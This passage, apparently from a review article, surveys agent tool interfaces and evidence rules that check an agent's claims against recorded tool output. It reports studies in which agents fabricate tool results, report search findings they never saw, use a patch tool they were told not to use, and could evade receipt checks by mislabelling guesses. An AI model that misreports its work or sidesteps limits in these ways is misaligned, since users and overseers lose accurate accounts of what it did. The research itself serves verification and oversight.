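Showing matches one at a time was worse than having no search commands, because the model tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or context. The linter helped because the model often got stuck after a bad edit. On the full benchmark, 90.5% of edit attempts eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after one failure. The linter's three-point gain is nine of the 300 tasks, which could partly be chance. Without the edit command, the model solved 23 fewer tasks, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance.

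Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent solved 10.7 percentage points more tasks than an agent with only the Linux shell, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked demonstration in its prompt. When both agents had one, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of tasks and the shell agent solved 11.0%, a gap of seven points.

SWE-agent's linter gave little control, because the model could still write broken code to a file through the ordinary shell.

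### Agents with only a shell

SWE-agent's developers now consider much of that interface unnecessary for more capable models. Their newer agent's only tool is bash, the standard Linux shell. According to the project's documentation, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, it solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by people. That score isn't directly comparable with SWE-agent's 18%, because the models and tasks differ, but it shows that an agent can do well without a special interface. SWE-bench uses this agent to compare language models.

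Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *The Devil Is in the Interface*. They had three models each attempt 65 bug-fixing problems ten times with each of six sets of tools, 11,700 runs in total. The tools in each set could do roughly the same things, and the share of problems solved was similar across all six sets.

Adding small structured tools for searching, viewing and editing to bash made the agents more consistent. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, the chance that nine attempts at the same problem would all succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose only from 25.2% to 28.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer malformed commands and broken edits, which would explain why the weakest model benefited most. The stronger models also used more input tokens with these tools, because they split up work they would otherwise have combined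 in one shell command. An agent that worked by writing Python programs took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens than one using bash.

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), Yang, Yu and Desell tested the commercial coding agents Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked with its full set of tools, with the shell but no editing tools, or with a single tool that runs Python and shell code. Pass rates on bug fixing and on computation tasks differed by less than three percentage points across set-ups. Costs varied more. On bug fixing, the single tool cost 19.9% less than the full set for Codex but 14.4% more for Claude Code, although the Claude Code difference could be due to chance.

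These results also show that removing a tool gives a developer little control. Without their editing tools, both agents fixed bugs about as often as before, because a shell can write files too. Yang, Yu and Desell could switch off Claude Code's editing tools, but Codex had no setting to disable its patch tool, so they told the model in the prompt not to use it. The model mostly complied. In the runs they audited, it used the patch tool 7 times in one restricted set-up and 4 times in the other, compared with 344 times when the tool was allowed. These counts exclude any edits it made through the shell.

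Structured tools for reading and editing code probably add little to the capability of current frontier models. They can still add control, because a structured call gives the file's path as a separate argument that the harness can check.

### Two ways to deliver a simulator's report

Many harnesses save long tool outputs to a file and let the agent open the parts it needs, which saves tokens. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy, using PHREEQC, a simulator of chemical reactions in water that always gives the same output for the same input. PHREEQC's report can exceed 800,000 characters. On request, the simulator also writes chosen values to a second file, with more digits than in the report.

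The agents answered multiple-choice questions by writing and running simulations. Zhang and colleagues first re-ran all 200 questions in an existing set and kept the 158 whose correct option exactly matched the simulator's printed result. They then varied how the report reached the agent:

- **Inline:** the harness puts the report in the tool result, leaving out the middle if it exceeds 100,000 characters.
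- **Table of contents:** the harness returns a list of the report's sections with their line numbers, and the agent opens the lines it wants.

With the table of contents, GPT-5.2 opened no part of the report in 60.3% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53.0% and GPT-5.4 in 41.8%. In those runs, the GPT models usually answered from a file they had defined themselves, which Zhang and colleagues call evidence substitution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in 10.5% of runs.

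The table of contents lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2 compared with inline delivery, though the drop for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant after correction for testing five models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within one point of their inline accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash, which Zhang and colleagues analysed separately, ran out of steps before answering on 80 of the 158 questions, compared with 33 when the report was inline.

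### A pH of 2.751

One question asks for the pH of pure water after the addition of a little sulphuric acid. The options are 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. With the table of contents, GPT-5.1 proceeded as follows:

1. It wrote an input file for the simulation, including a request to write the pH to a separate file.
2. It ran the simulation. The tool result listed the output files and the sections of the report, including the one that contained the pH.
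3. It opened its own file, which gave the pH as 2.75065.
4. It answered 2.750.

The correct pH is 2.751, but the model cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. It never opened the report, which gave the correct value. With the report inline, the same model answered correctly.

In some runs, the model saw a value that rounds to the correct option but truncates to a wrong one. GPT-5.2 chose the truncated option in 26 of 35 such runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

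### Computing a value, seeing it and answering with it

A wrong answer could also come from a badly designed simulation. To find out where each run failed, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt every input file as it stood when the agent used it, and ran all 11,007 simulator calls again. For the 137 questions with numerical answers, they then checked three things:

1. Did any of the agent's simulations print the correct value?
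2. If so, did that value reach the model in a tool result?
3. If the model saw the value, did it choose the matching option?

The three rates combine into the overall accuracy:

```
accuracy = P(computed) × P(seen, if computed) × P(answered, if seen)
           + share of runs answered correctly without seeing the value
```

This table gives each rate with the report inline, followed by the rate with the table of contents:

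| Model | Computed | Seen, if computed | Answered, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 52.6% → 54.5% | 98.6% → 85.3% | 94.4% → 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% → 62.5% | 96.6% → 90.7% | 95.3% → 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7% → 80.0% | 96.0% → 91.2% | 99.0% → 89.0% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often with the table of contents as without it. With it, however, they saw that value less often, and when they did see it, they gave it as their answer less often. GPT-5.4 showed the same two declines, but it also computed the right value more often with the table of contents, which offset most of their effect on its final score.

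The method needs no human or language model as a judge. It can give the wrong label when the correct number happens to appear on a line about something else. Zhang and colleagues read 58 of the numerical runs by hand and agreed with the automatic label in 52.

### Holding the simulation fixed

The comparison so far has two weaknesses. The agents wrote new simulations in every run, and the tool descriptions differed. The inline version's description discouraged extra reading while the other's required it, and the wording of a tool description alone can mislead a model.

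Zhang and colleagues therefore took GPT-5.2's recorded inline runs and stopped each one after its first successful simulation, before the model saw the result. They then continued each run twice, once with the report inline and once with the table of contents. Both continuations had the same history, files and system prompt. The model could read files and answer, but it couldn't run the simulator again.

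Over three repeats of 131 questions, GPT-5.2 answered 280 of 393 correctly (71.2%) with the report inline and 243 (61.8%) with the table of contents, a drop of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). This is the study's strongest result, because only how the report was delivered could have caused the difference.

### Telling the agent which file to trust

If the models were simply bad at rounding, a reminder of how to round should help. If they were reading the wrong file, it should help more to name the right one. Zhang and colleagues tried both instructions, repeating them in every tool result. They also tried a hybrid with no added instruction, in which the harness delivered the report inline if it fitted within 100,000 characters and otherwise gave the table of contents. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

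| Delivery | Report skipped | Correct, if value seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of contents | 57.0% | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| With a rounding instruction | 55.1% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| With an instruction naming the report | 0% | 98.8% | 66.8% |
| Hybrid | 5.3% | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| Inline | 0% | 95.3% | 67.7% |

Naming the report in the instruction improved accuracy, but explaining how to round did not. The size of the gain is less certain because the table-of-contents run in this comparison scored unusually well. GPT-5.2's gain is 3.5 points against that run and 7.9 points against all five such runs. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% with the instruction that named the report, about eight points above its average with either the plain table of contents or inline delivery. GPT-5.1 also improved but stayed about five points below its inline accuracy.

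The successful repair was an instruction, so it can't guarantee that the model reads the report. GPT-5.1 still skipped the report in 1.6% of runs, and Zhang and colleagues tested only one wording. The hybrid comes closer to a guarantee because, when a report fits, its text enters the conversation whatever the model does. But the harness can't make the model use that text. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered correctly in only three of the 12 inline and hybrid runs where they had both the report's value and a longer version of it that truncates to a wrong option.

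A harness could also refuse an answer until the agent has opened the evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite Roh and Han (2026), who tried such a rule with agents that search documents and found that it raised accuracy. Like Claude Code's read-before-edit rule, the rule would establish only that the text had reached the model.

The harm in the PHREEQC study also depended on answer options that differed in the last digit. When GPT-5.4 had to supply the number instead of choosing from options, it skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions, with little apparent effect on its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues ran the GPT models without choosing a reasoning setting, and newer models may do better. Even so, an agent that answers from its own file could cause problems wherever that file can differ from the official output.

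### Reading a simulation while it runs

PHREEQC finishes before the agent reads anything. Simulations of soil as thousands of separate particles can run for hours or days, and an agent that waits for the end may waste that time on a mistake in the set-up. Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026), in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, built an interface through which an agent can read, change or stop such a simulation as it runs. They set four criteria for it:

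- **Correctness:** the interface must give a true picture of the simulation.
- **Coverage:** it must serve everything the agent needs to do.
- **Orthogonality:** its operations should overlap as little as possible.
- **Simplicity:** it should achieve all this with as little machinery as possible.

Han and colleagues kept a tool that runs arbitrary code so that the agent can use the full range of simulator commands. PFC, one of their two simulators, has thousands. If each command were a separate tool, the harness could check every call against a schema, but the schemas would fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The agent instead gets two tools for looking up commands in the manual, one that runs any short piece of code, and four for managing long simulations. The code tool also lets the agent inspect quantities that the simulation script wasn't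 written to record.

The simulator rejects commands that don't exist, but it can't prevent semantic misuse. In tests, some agents recorded pressures in pascals in a column meant for kilopascals, and others reversed a sign. They found these mistakes only because the results looked absurd.

Correctness is easier to enforce because the software doesn't need to know why the agent wants the data. If the simulation advanced while the agent's code was reading it, two values could come from different moments. The software therefore runs each short piece of code within a single step of the simulation. It also refuses code that would advance the simulation while a long task is running.

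Han and colleagues asked seven language models to adjust a model of sand until it matched laboratory measurements. Each language model had three sessions, and 20 of the 21 sessions succeeded. In eight sessions, the agent stopped a running simulation because of something it had read. In two of these, GPT-6.1-sol saw that the walls meant to compress the sand were not moving. The failed session, with Kimi K3, was the only one in which the agent never consulted the manual, and the agent used five of its twelve permitted submissions on invalid calls. The interface did not require the agent to look up commands before using them.

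The trial shows that current models can use the interface, but not how much it helps. Han and colleagues did not test agents without live access or compare the agents' time and results with a human modeller's.

### Inspecting hardware signals

*VeriTrace* (Liu and Yu, 2026) uses a much narrower tool to find faults in digital circuits written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Simulating a circuit produces a waveform, a record of every signal's value over time. An error in the output may have started many clock cycles earlier in another part of the circuit, but some earlier systems showed the agent only the inputs and outputs at the moment of the first error.

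VeriTrace's Inspector agent can query any signals over any period:

1. It names the signals it wants to see and gives a start and end time.
2. The tool returns those values as text.
3. The Inspector forms a hypothesis and either asks again, up to a fixed limit, or writes a diagnosis.
4. A second agent, the Debugger, edits the circuit on the basis of the diagnosis.
5. The harness simulates the new version and keeps it only if the number of wrong outputs has fallen. Otherwise, it restores the old version.

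The last step guarantees that an accepted edit reduces the number of errors the tests detect, though the edit could still introduce errors the tests miss. The guarantee also relies on the tests being sound, and in VeriTrace another agent modifies the test program to record every signal.

On a benchmark of 156 circuit problems, VeriTrace with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 98.29% without the Inspector and 100% with it, averaged over three runs. The difference is eight of 468 attempts. Seven of those were on three problems with finite-state machines, circuits whose behaviour depends on a stored state, where tracing a fault back through time is most useful. On one of these three problems, total token use fell from about 620,000 to 110,000 because the Debugger no longer rewrote the whole circuit after repeated failures. Across all problems, the Inspector reduced token use by 18%.

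Liu and Yu attribute the gain to the freedom to choose signals and times. But their comparison removes the whole Inspector, so the gain could also come from having a separate agent for diagnosis. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since the full system solved 97.4% with the older Claude Sonnet 4.0. The benchmark is also limited to single modules with tests provided, while industrial designs can have thousands of signals.

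### Narrow and general interfaces

A waveform query contains a list of signals and two times. The harness can check all of these, and the query cannot change the circuit. A shell command, however, is a single piece of text, so checking it against a schema reveals almost nothing about what it will do.

Developers have to remove or confine the shell to get the kind of control that a waveform query allows, and this can reduce an agent's capability. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared five interfaces on two benchmarks of office work. Bash alone scored higher than both interfaces without a shell, and adding typed tools to bash did not detectably improve the results. In *CUAWright* (2026), an instruction not to inspect, create or edit files through the terminal lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 12.1 points. The instruction restricted more than reading, because the agent normally used files to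 store notes and build reusable tools.

The restrictions that Yang, Yu and Desell tested had almost no effect on pass rates, but their agents could always run arbitrary code. The harm seems to come from losing general code execution rather than from having fewer tools. A narrow interface can work well when its designers know in advance which queries the agent will need. Signals and times cover most of what an engineer looks for in a waveform, but no comparably short list covers the thousands of commands in a soil simulator.

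When an agent needs a general tool, the harness can still enforce rules about when and where its code runs. Han and colleagues do this for reads inside a single step, and a sandbox does it for files and networks. A rule such as "open the report before answering" is harder to enforce when the agent has a general tool. The harness can enforce it if all reading goes through a tool that records which file the agent opened. If the agent can also read files with its own scripts, the harness may block an agent that has read the report, or accept a script that opened the file but never showed its contents to the model.

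## Tests of rules that tie an agent's claims to tool output

An agent usually finishes by reporting to its user, and most checks on tool calls do not cover that report. An agent that has made only permitted calls can still misstate what they returned. Evidence rules address this problem. Under such a rule, a claim counts only if a recorded tool output supports it.

Suppose an agent tells its user, "You have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline." Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses this sentence to show how many things can go wrong in a single claim. They come down to four questions:

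1. Did the call happen? The agent may never have searched the mailbox.
2. Did it return this? The search may have found two emails, or five.
3. Does the output support the claim? The emails may be from Alice but about something else.
4. Is the output itself accurate? The search may have covered only part of the mailbox.

Code can determine from the harness's record whether a call happened and, often, what it returned. Deciding whether the output supports a claim usually takes some judgement about meaning. The record alone cannot show whether the output was accurate, because it contains only what the tool reported.

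### Calls that never happened

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) counted how often agents report tool results without running a tool. Thirteen agents worked on calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks with simulated tools. Except for the calendar, these tools always return the same output for the same arguments, so Gurram could recompute the correct result of a call instead of asking a person or a language model to judge the answer. Replaying 10,396 stored results through the simulator reproduced every one.

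Gurram's validator passes a run only if it meets four conditions:

- The agent made every call the task required, in an acceptable order.
- The calls ran with the right arguments.
- Any changes to stored data were the ones the task called for.
- The answer contains every required value, and each value in it comes from the correct tool output, from the user's request or from a simple calculation on them.

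A separate text rule counts a run as fabricated tool use if the agent obtained no tool output but its answer asserts a result or action that depends on such output. Refusals, placeholders and statements of intent do not count. The validator's own category is slightly broader and also includes false claims that a change succeeded.

| Model | Fabricated, text rule | Fabricated, validator |
|---|---|---|
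| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% | not available |

The text rule's rates are lower bounds because it missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged. Ordinary scoring made the scale of the problem easy to overlook. On the same 306 runs, comparing keywords with the benchmark's reference answers gave Gemini-2.0-Flash a score of 63.4%, while the validator gave it 5.6%. The reference answers only described the task, so an answer could match one by naming the right city without giving a real temperature.

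Most of the fabrication came from the harness, which required models to write out each action as text and gave priority to any final answer in the reply. The commercial models made no tool call in 469 runs. In 462 of these, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer without running the action. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this setup and in 93.5% with its native function calling.

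These figures therefore describe fairly old models in one badly designed loop, and do not measure how often a current agent invents a tool call. But they show that a developer can remove much of this kind of fabrication without improving the model. As Gurram suggests, the harness can reject a final answer that follows an action it has not yet run. The simulated tools do not seem to have caused the fabrication. In a small trial with four OpenAI models, it occurred in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

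An agent can also make a call, get nothing back and report a finding anyway. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents with a search tool that refuses when it has no answer. Search-R1, a model trained to use search, almost never gave up. It searched more and then answered wrongly, and in 72% of those wrong episodes it reported a finding in its reasoning that it had never seen. Checking only that the agent had called the search tool would have passed every one of these episodes, so the rule has to check what the tool returned.

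### Signed receipts

Basu's system, NabaOS, checks the agent's statements against receipts that the harness issues for each call:

1. The user asks for Alice's emails, and the harness runs the search.
2. The harness writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and the raw output, the number of results, extracted facts such as senders and subjects, and the time. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
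3. The model receives the raw output and the receipt's identifier, along with an instruction to tag each factual claim with its type and the receipt behind it.
4. The model writes its answer and the tags.
5. A checking program looks up each receipt, verifies the signature and applies the test for that type of claim.
6. The user sees the answer with trust labels that range from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

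Basu takes the types from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified knowledge by its source. For a direct report, the count and facts must match the receipt. For an inference, such as "Alice seems worried", the program checks only that the emails the inference is based on exist. A claim that nothing was found requires a receipt with zero results, and a claim credited to a website requires a record that the agent fetched the page. The program flags everything else as unverifiable.

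The model cannot forge a receipt without the key. Basu says that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two fingerprints and the time. If the software follows that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could alter the count or the extracted facts without invalidating the signature. An auditor could detect the change only by checking the raw output.

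Basu tested the system on 1,800 example answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Two thirds contained an error that Basu had inserted, with 200 examples of each kind:

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a direct report | 82.3% |
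| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system also raised false alarms on 4% of the correct answers. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. The system missed 5.8% of the invented calls, which is a little surprising because Basu describes that check as a simple lookup. Perhaps the difficulty is in finding the claims in ordinary prose before looking them up. Models followed the tagging instruction only 85% to 92% of the time, and NabaOS treats an untagged answer as entirely ungrounded.

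Inserted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. Changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" directly contradicts the receipt, while a real agent may paraphrase an email in a subtly misleading way. Basu acknowledges that receipts do not cover such paraphrases, bad reasoning from correct facts, or tools that return wrong data. A model that consistently tagged its guesses as direct reports could also evade part of the check.

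Claims in answers labeled "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the exceptions came from errors in the tool's output. Claims with no tool evidence were still correct 71.2% of the time, so a rule that blocks unsupported claims will also block many true ones.

### Quotations and names that must appear in the output

A stricter rule requires the agent to point to the exact words it relies on. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to do this for questions about images, which it answers with tools for reading text, describing pictures, searching the web and calculating. The model attaches a small record to each sentence of its answer. The record names the tool call, such as the second use of the text reader, quotes the supporting passage and states how the sentence relates to it:

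- **Quotation:** the sentence repeats the output almost word for word.
- **Compression:** the sentence summarises a longer output.
- **Inference:** the sentence follows from the output by reasoning or calculation.

In all three cases, the quoted passage must be an exact substring of that tool's output. For example, if the text reader returned "Yamaha", the model may cite "Yamaha" to support the sentence "The visible text reads 'Yamaha'." Ordinary code could enforce this rule with a single comparison, which would reject any invented quotation.

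Yu and colleagues give the substring requirement as an instruction to the model that wrote their training examples. To score the finished system, they instead ask Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the cited call exists, whether the quotation comes from it and whether the stated relation is reasonable. The last question needs judgement, but using a language model for all three gives up the certainty that an exact comparison would provide for quotations.

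During training, a wrong answer or a single bad record reduces the reward to zero. A further reward favours answers that cite a larger share of the tool calls the agent made. Yu and colleagues compared the result with the same eight-billion-parameter model trained on tool use alone:

| Training | Correct answers | All records pass the judge | Tool calls on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only | 70.9% | no records | 4,949 |
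| Examples with records | 73.6% | 77.5% | 4,034 |
| Examples, then rewards | 78.2% | 93.6% | 3,486 |

The agent answered more questions correctly with fewer calls, so requiring evidence did not reduce its performance here. It is less clear that the strict penalty for bad records is what improved them. When Yu and colleagues removed that penalty, 91.7% of answers still passed the judge, and when they removed the reward for citing more of the calls, 87.3% did. A record lets the user check the cited passage but, as they point out, even a perfect record would not prove that the model relied on that passage.

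*AgentLTL*, the framework for scoring how well agents follow procedures, includes a looser rule that needs no records from the model. Let *a* be the final answer and τ the trace. The software extracts every identifier, file path and number from the answer, a set called ent(*a*), and compares it with out(τ), the set of such items in the tool outputs:

```
grounded(a, τ)  ⇔  for every e in ent(a), e is also in out(τ)
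```

The researchers tested the rule on 160 questions about where a public function or class is defined in one of 16 Python repositories. Three models, which could list folders and read files, answered each question under an ordinary prompt and under a strict one that told them to use only retrieved evidence or refuse. Running each combination twice gave 1,917 valid traces.

| Model | Prompt | Correct, grounded | Correct, not grounded | Wrong, grounded | Wrong, not grounded |
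|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Ordinary | 3.4% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 4.1% | 3.8% | 50.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Ordinary | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 0.3% | 59.4% | 3.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Ordinary | 0.0% | 48.8% | 1.6% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 3.4% | 44.7% | 9.7% | 42.2% |

Under the ordinary prompt, the two larger models answered correctly about half the time, but the trace supported none of their correct answers. They were probably recalling well-known code from training. Their accuracy was lower on less popular repositories, which fits this explanation, although popularity may also correlate with size and complexity. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed similar recall in *Search Engines Never Say No*, where they answered correctly without any supporting passage on 39% of the questions that the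 search tool could not answer.

Most answers from the larger models remained ungrounded under the strict prompt. The few additional grounded traces were mostly refusals, which satisfy the rule because they name no files or functions to check. A model could score 100% by refusing every question, so the grounding rate is hard to interpret without the number of correct answers.

A harness that enforced this rule under the ordinary prompt would have rejected every answer from the larger Qwen model, including the half that were correct. That may be acceptable to an auditor who needs to see the evidence, but most programmers looking for a function would rather have an unsupported answer than none.

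The rule may also be a poor measure of support. A language-model judge that read the traces accepted 6.4% of the answers, while the rule accepted 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, which is barely better than chance when both reject most answers. Together, these figures imply that the rule rejected about 60% of the answers that the judge accepted. This contradicts *AgentLTL*'s interpretation that the rule is necessary but not sufficient for support.

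Pattern matching can also fail in simpler ways. One rule in a monitor that Gurram tested withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool output. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule withheld 62 answers. In a matched run without the monitor, only 24% of the answers to those tasks were wrong, compared with 56% across all tasks. The rule chose poorly partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as data. These percentages come from the same unreliable keyword scoring, but the monitor as a whole also did worse than chance when scored by the validator. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, of which the unmonitored agent had got 100 wrong. Choosing 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers.

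### From a genuine output to a supported claim

An answer can match a genuine tool output and still be wrong because the output belongs to a different question. Gurram tested this by altering one argument of the agent's first call so that it still fitted the schema, such as by replacing London with Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In more than half of the runs that the change spoiled, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. (The fabrication rates above come from the altered runs, though the change cannot affect an agent that makes no call.)

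If the agent reports Manchester's temperature as London's, the number still matches the tool output, but the validator catches the error because it uses the user's request to determine which call the agent should have made. When three language models voted on the same runs, with only the benchmark's task descriptions to compare against, the measured increase was just 2.5 points.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address a related mix-up. An auditor may have a valid citation and a valid log of tool calls without being able to tell whether the two belong to the same answer. Their system, EC-Agent, keeps one record for each claim, which contains:

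- the claim's exact position in the answer,
- the cited passage, its location in the source and its fingerprint,
- a fingerprint of the ordered events that led to the answer,
- the version of the source and whether the agent had access to it.

Another fingerprint ties these parts together. To check a record, a program rebuilds each part from the stored files and accepts the record only if they all match. Hu and colleagues tried 1,280 substitutions, such as attaching a claim to evidence from another run, and the program caught 1,275. When a claim had moved to another record, the program caught 99.2% of cases using the combined record, but only 18.0% using a citation and a separate log. The records had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed, which was 71.1% with them and 71.4% without.

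A consistent record may still not support the claim, and EC-Agent decides that separately. Its simplest test accepts a claim if the passage contains it or at least half of its distinct words:

```
words shared by claim and passage / words in claim ≥ 0.5
```

The word test is easy to fool. In one experiment, the consistency checks rejected all 144 records that Hu and colleagues had damaged, but the word test accepted all 16 claims that they had written to share words with a passage that did not support them. They then added a guard that looks for conflicting numbers, names and contradictions. On 384 claims that people had judged independently, the guard reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted from 32.3% to 7.3%. On kinds of error that they had not used to develop the guard, it accepted 9.4%, compared with 12.5% for a language-model judge. However, it found support for only 45% of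 the claims that needed it, compared with 58% for the word test.

EC-Agent can therefore guarantee that a record is internally consistent, as long as the software that wrote it did not falsify it. Its decision about whether the record supports a claim is an estimate with a known error rate. Reporting the two results separately seems sensible, since a user who saw a single "verified" label could easily mistake the estimate for a guarantee.

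Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, ask a more basic question: whether the record contains enough to settle the claim at all. They study claims about experiments with agents rather than statements by agents, but their definition applies to both. Let τ be a complete run, φ(τ) the part of it that the record keeps, and c(τ) the truth about the claim. The record is sufficient for the claim if

```
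for all runs τ1 and τ2:
  if φ(τ1) = φ(τ2), then c(τ1) = c(τ2)
```

In other words, if two runs leave identical records, the claim must be true in both or false in both. Their main example is a simulated market in which agents buy and sell. A buyer's gain from a purchase is the goods' value to that buyer, minus the price and minus the value of the buyer's best alternative. A transcript that shows only the offers and the price is consistent with many private valuations, so it cannot determine the gain, even if it is signed.

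Zhu and Chang apply the definition to twelve claims about this market. None can be settled from the final scores alone, the scores with a transcript, or an ordinary signed receipt. A full record of each transaction, including the buyer's private valuation, settles six. The other six also need information about the whole experiment, such as whether the compared groups followed the same protocol. ClaimReceipt's complete record settles all twelve, though only because Zhu and Chang chose its contents to fit those claims.

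The checking program returns a verdict of pass, invalid or inconclusive. It rejected one comparison because the two groups of agents made their offers in different formats. In another, a guardrail appeared to raise the measured outcome by 37.6, but the 95% interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, so the verdict was inconclusive. The program also checks the runs against a list that the experimenters commit to in advance, to find any that are missing, but it cannot detect runs that were never listed. When Zhu and Chang withheld the final receipt of one of 30 runs, the program could no longer confirm that the set was complete.

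The program's verdicts depend on rules that other people have to understand. Zhu and Chang gave a language model the written specification and asked it to predict the program's verdict in eleven cases, and it got three right. The test was small and informal, but it is some reason to doubt that outsiders would apply the rules the same way.

### Making the agent read first

Another approach is to make the agent look at its evidence before answering. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) tested such a rule with agents that answered questions by searching for scientific papers and then searching inside them. If an agent tried to run a new search or answer without looking inside any of the papers it had just found, the harness replaced that action with a search inside the highest-ranked unread paper. The agents made 27.4% more searches inside papers, but the number of correct answers stayed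 the same, because 60 answers changed from wrong to right and 60 changed from right to wrong.

The rule mostly led agents to the wrong papers. They looked inside the paper they needed on 199 questions with the rule and 191 without it. A harness can easily check that an agent has opened a document, but checking that it opened the right one takes nearly as much information as answering the question. Such a rule should work better when the right source is known in advance, as with a simulator's official report.

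### When the output leaves something out

All of these rules treat the tool's output as the standard of truth, but a correct output can still lack information the agent needs. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated analysis that subtracted past climate data from a model's projection of the future and presented the difference as climate change. The past data came from a reanalysis, which blends observations with a different model, so the difference also included the projection model's bias. Both datasets were accurate, but the files contained no warning against comparing them, and the mistake went unnoticed until a later review.

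In that case, experts in the field had the missing knowledge. Often the tool's own code has the missing fact but doesn't print it. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found several examples in a research assistant for the historical archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. A user could ask how many documents dated from 1920. The archive held 4,772, but the search tool fetched at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)".

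The code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model is called a formatter. Jeffries identified four families of defects in the archive's formatters:

- **Coverage:** a search reported that it had covered the full text of a document when it had stopped after a million characters.
- **Totals:** a search gave the number of results it had fetched as the number that existed.
- **Estimates:** a tool gave a page number that it had guessed from the position of a word, without marking it as a guess.
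- **Identifiers:** the output did not show whether a number referred to a document or to a scanned page.

For each family, Jeffries wrote a repaired version of the output that supplied the missing information. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered the same questions from the original and the repaired text, five times each. The main results cover 960 answers to 32 cases:

| Defect | Answers with unsupported claims, original wording | Repaired wording |
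|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 8% |
| Totals | 62% | 0% |
| Estimates | 100% | 20% |
| Identifiers | 100% | 94% |

The repair reduced unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points in the first three families. The rate for totals started lower because Jeffries counted only claims about the whole archive and allowed true answers such as "the search returned 20".

These results do not estimate how often agents mislead users, because Jeffries picked cases where the defects mattered and the agents had to answer from one output without further calls. The repaired wording also added instructions along with facts. In the coverage cases, for example, it included an instruction not to say that the term was absent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from following instructions rather than having better information.

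Other evidence suggests that the wording of a tool's output matters a good deal. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-8B received questions that the tool could not answer. They declined to answer 79.4% of the time when the tool returned an empty list, 92.5% when it returned a direct instruction not to answer, and 29.2% when it returned irrelevant passages with only a mild warning.

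Better wording almost never prevented mistakes with identifiers. The user had asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number. Even when the output labelled it as a document number, the agents usually presented it as the scan's. Only 7 of 120 answers mentioned that the scan number was missing. Nearly every document number in the archive was also a valid number for some unrelated scan, so a tool that accepted any existing scan number would return the wrong page without an error. Jeffries concludes that identifiers need types or validation in the software. The study did not test that remedy, but a schema can prevent this kind of mistake if the two sorts of number have different forms.

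Jeffries also gave false answers to the same three models acting as verifiers, and asked whether the tool's output supported them. One false answer was that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from 1920. Each verifier judged 30 false answers in the coverage, totals and estimates families. The verifiers accepted all 90 when the tool's output had its original wording and rejected all 90 when it had the repaired wording. The answers were identical in both conditions, so only the tool's text could have changed the verdicts.

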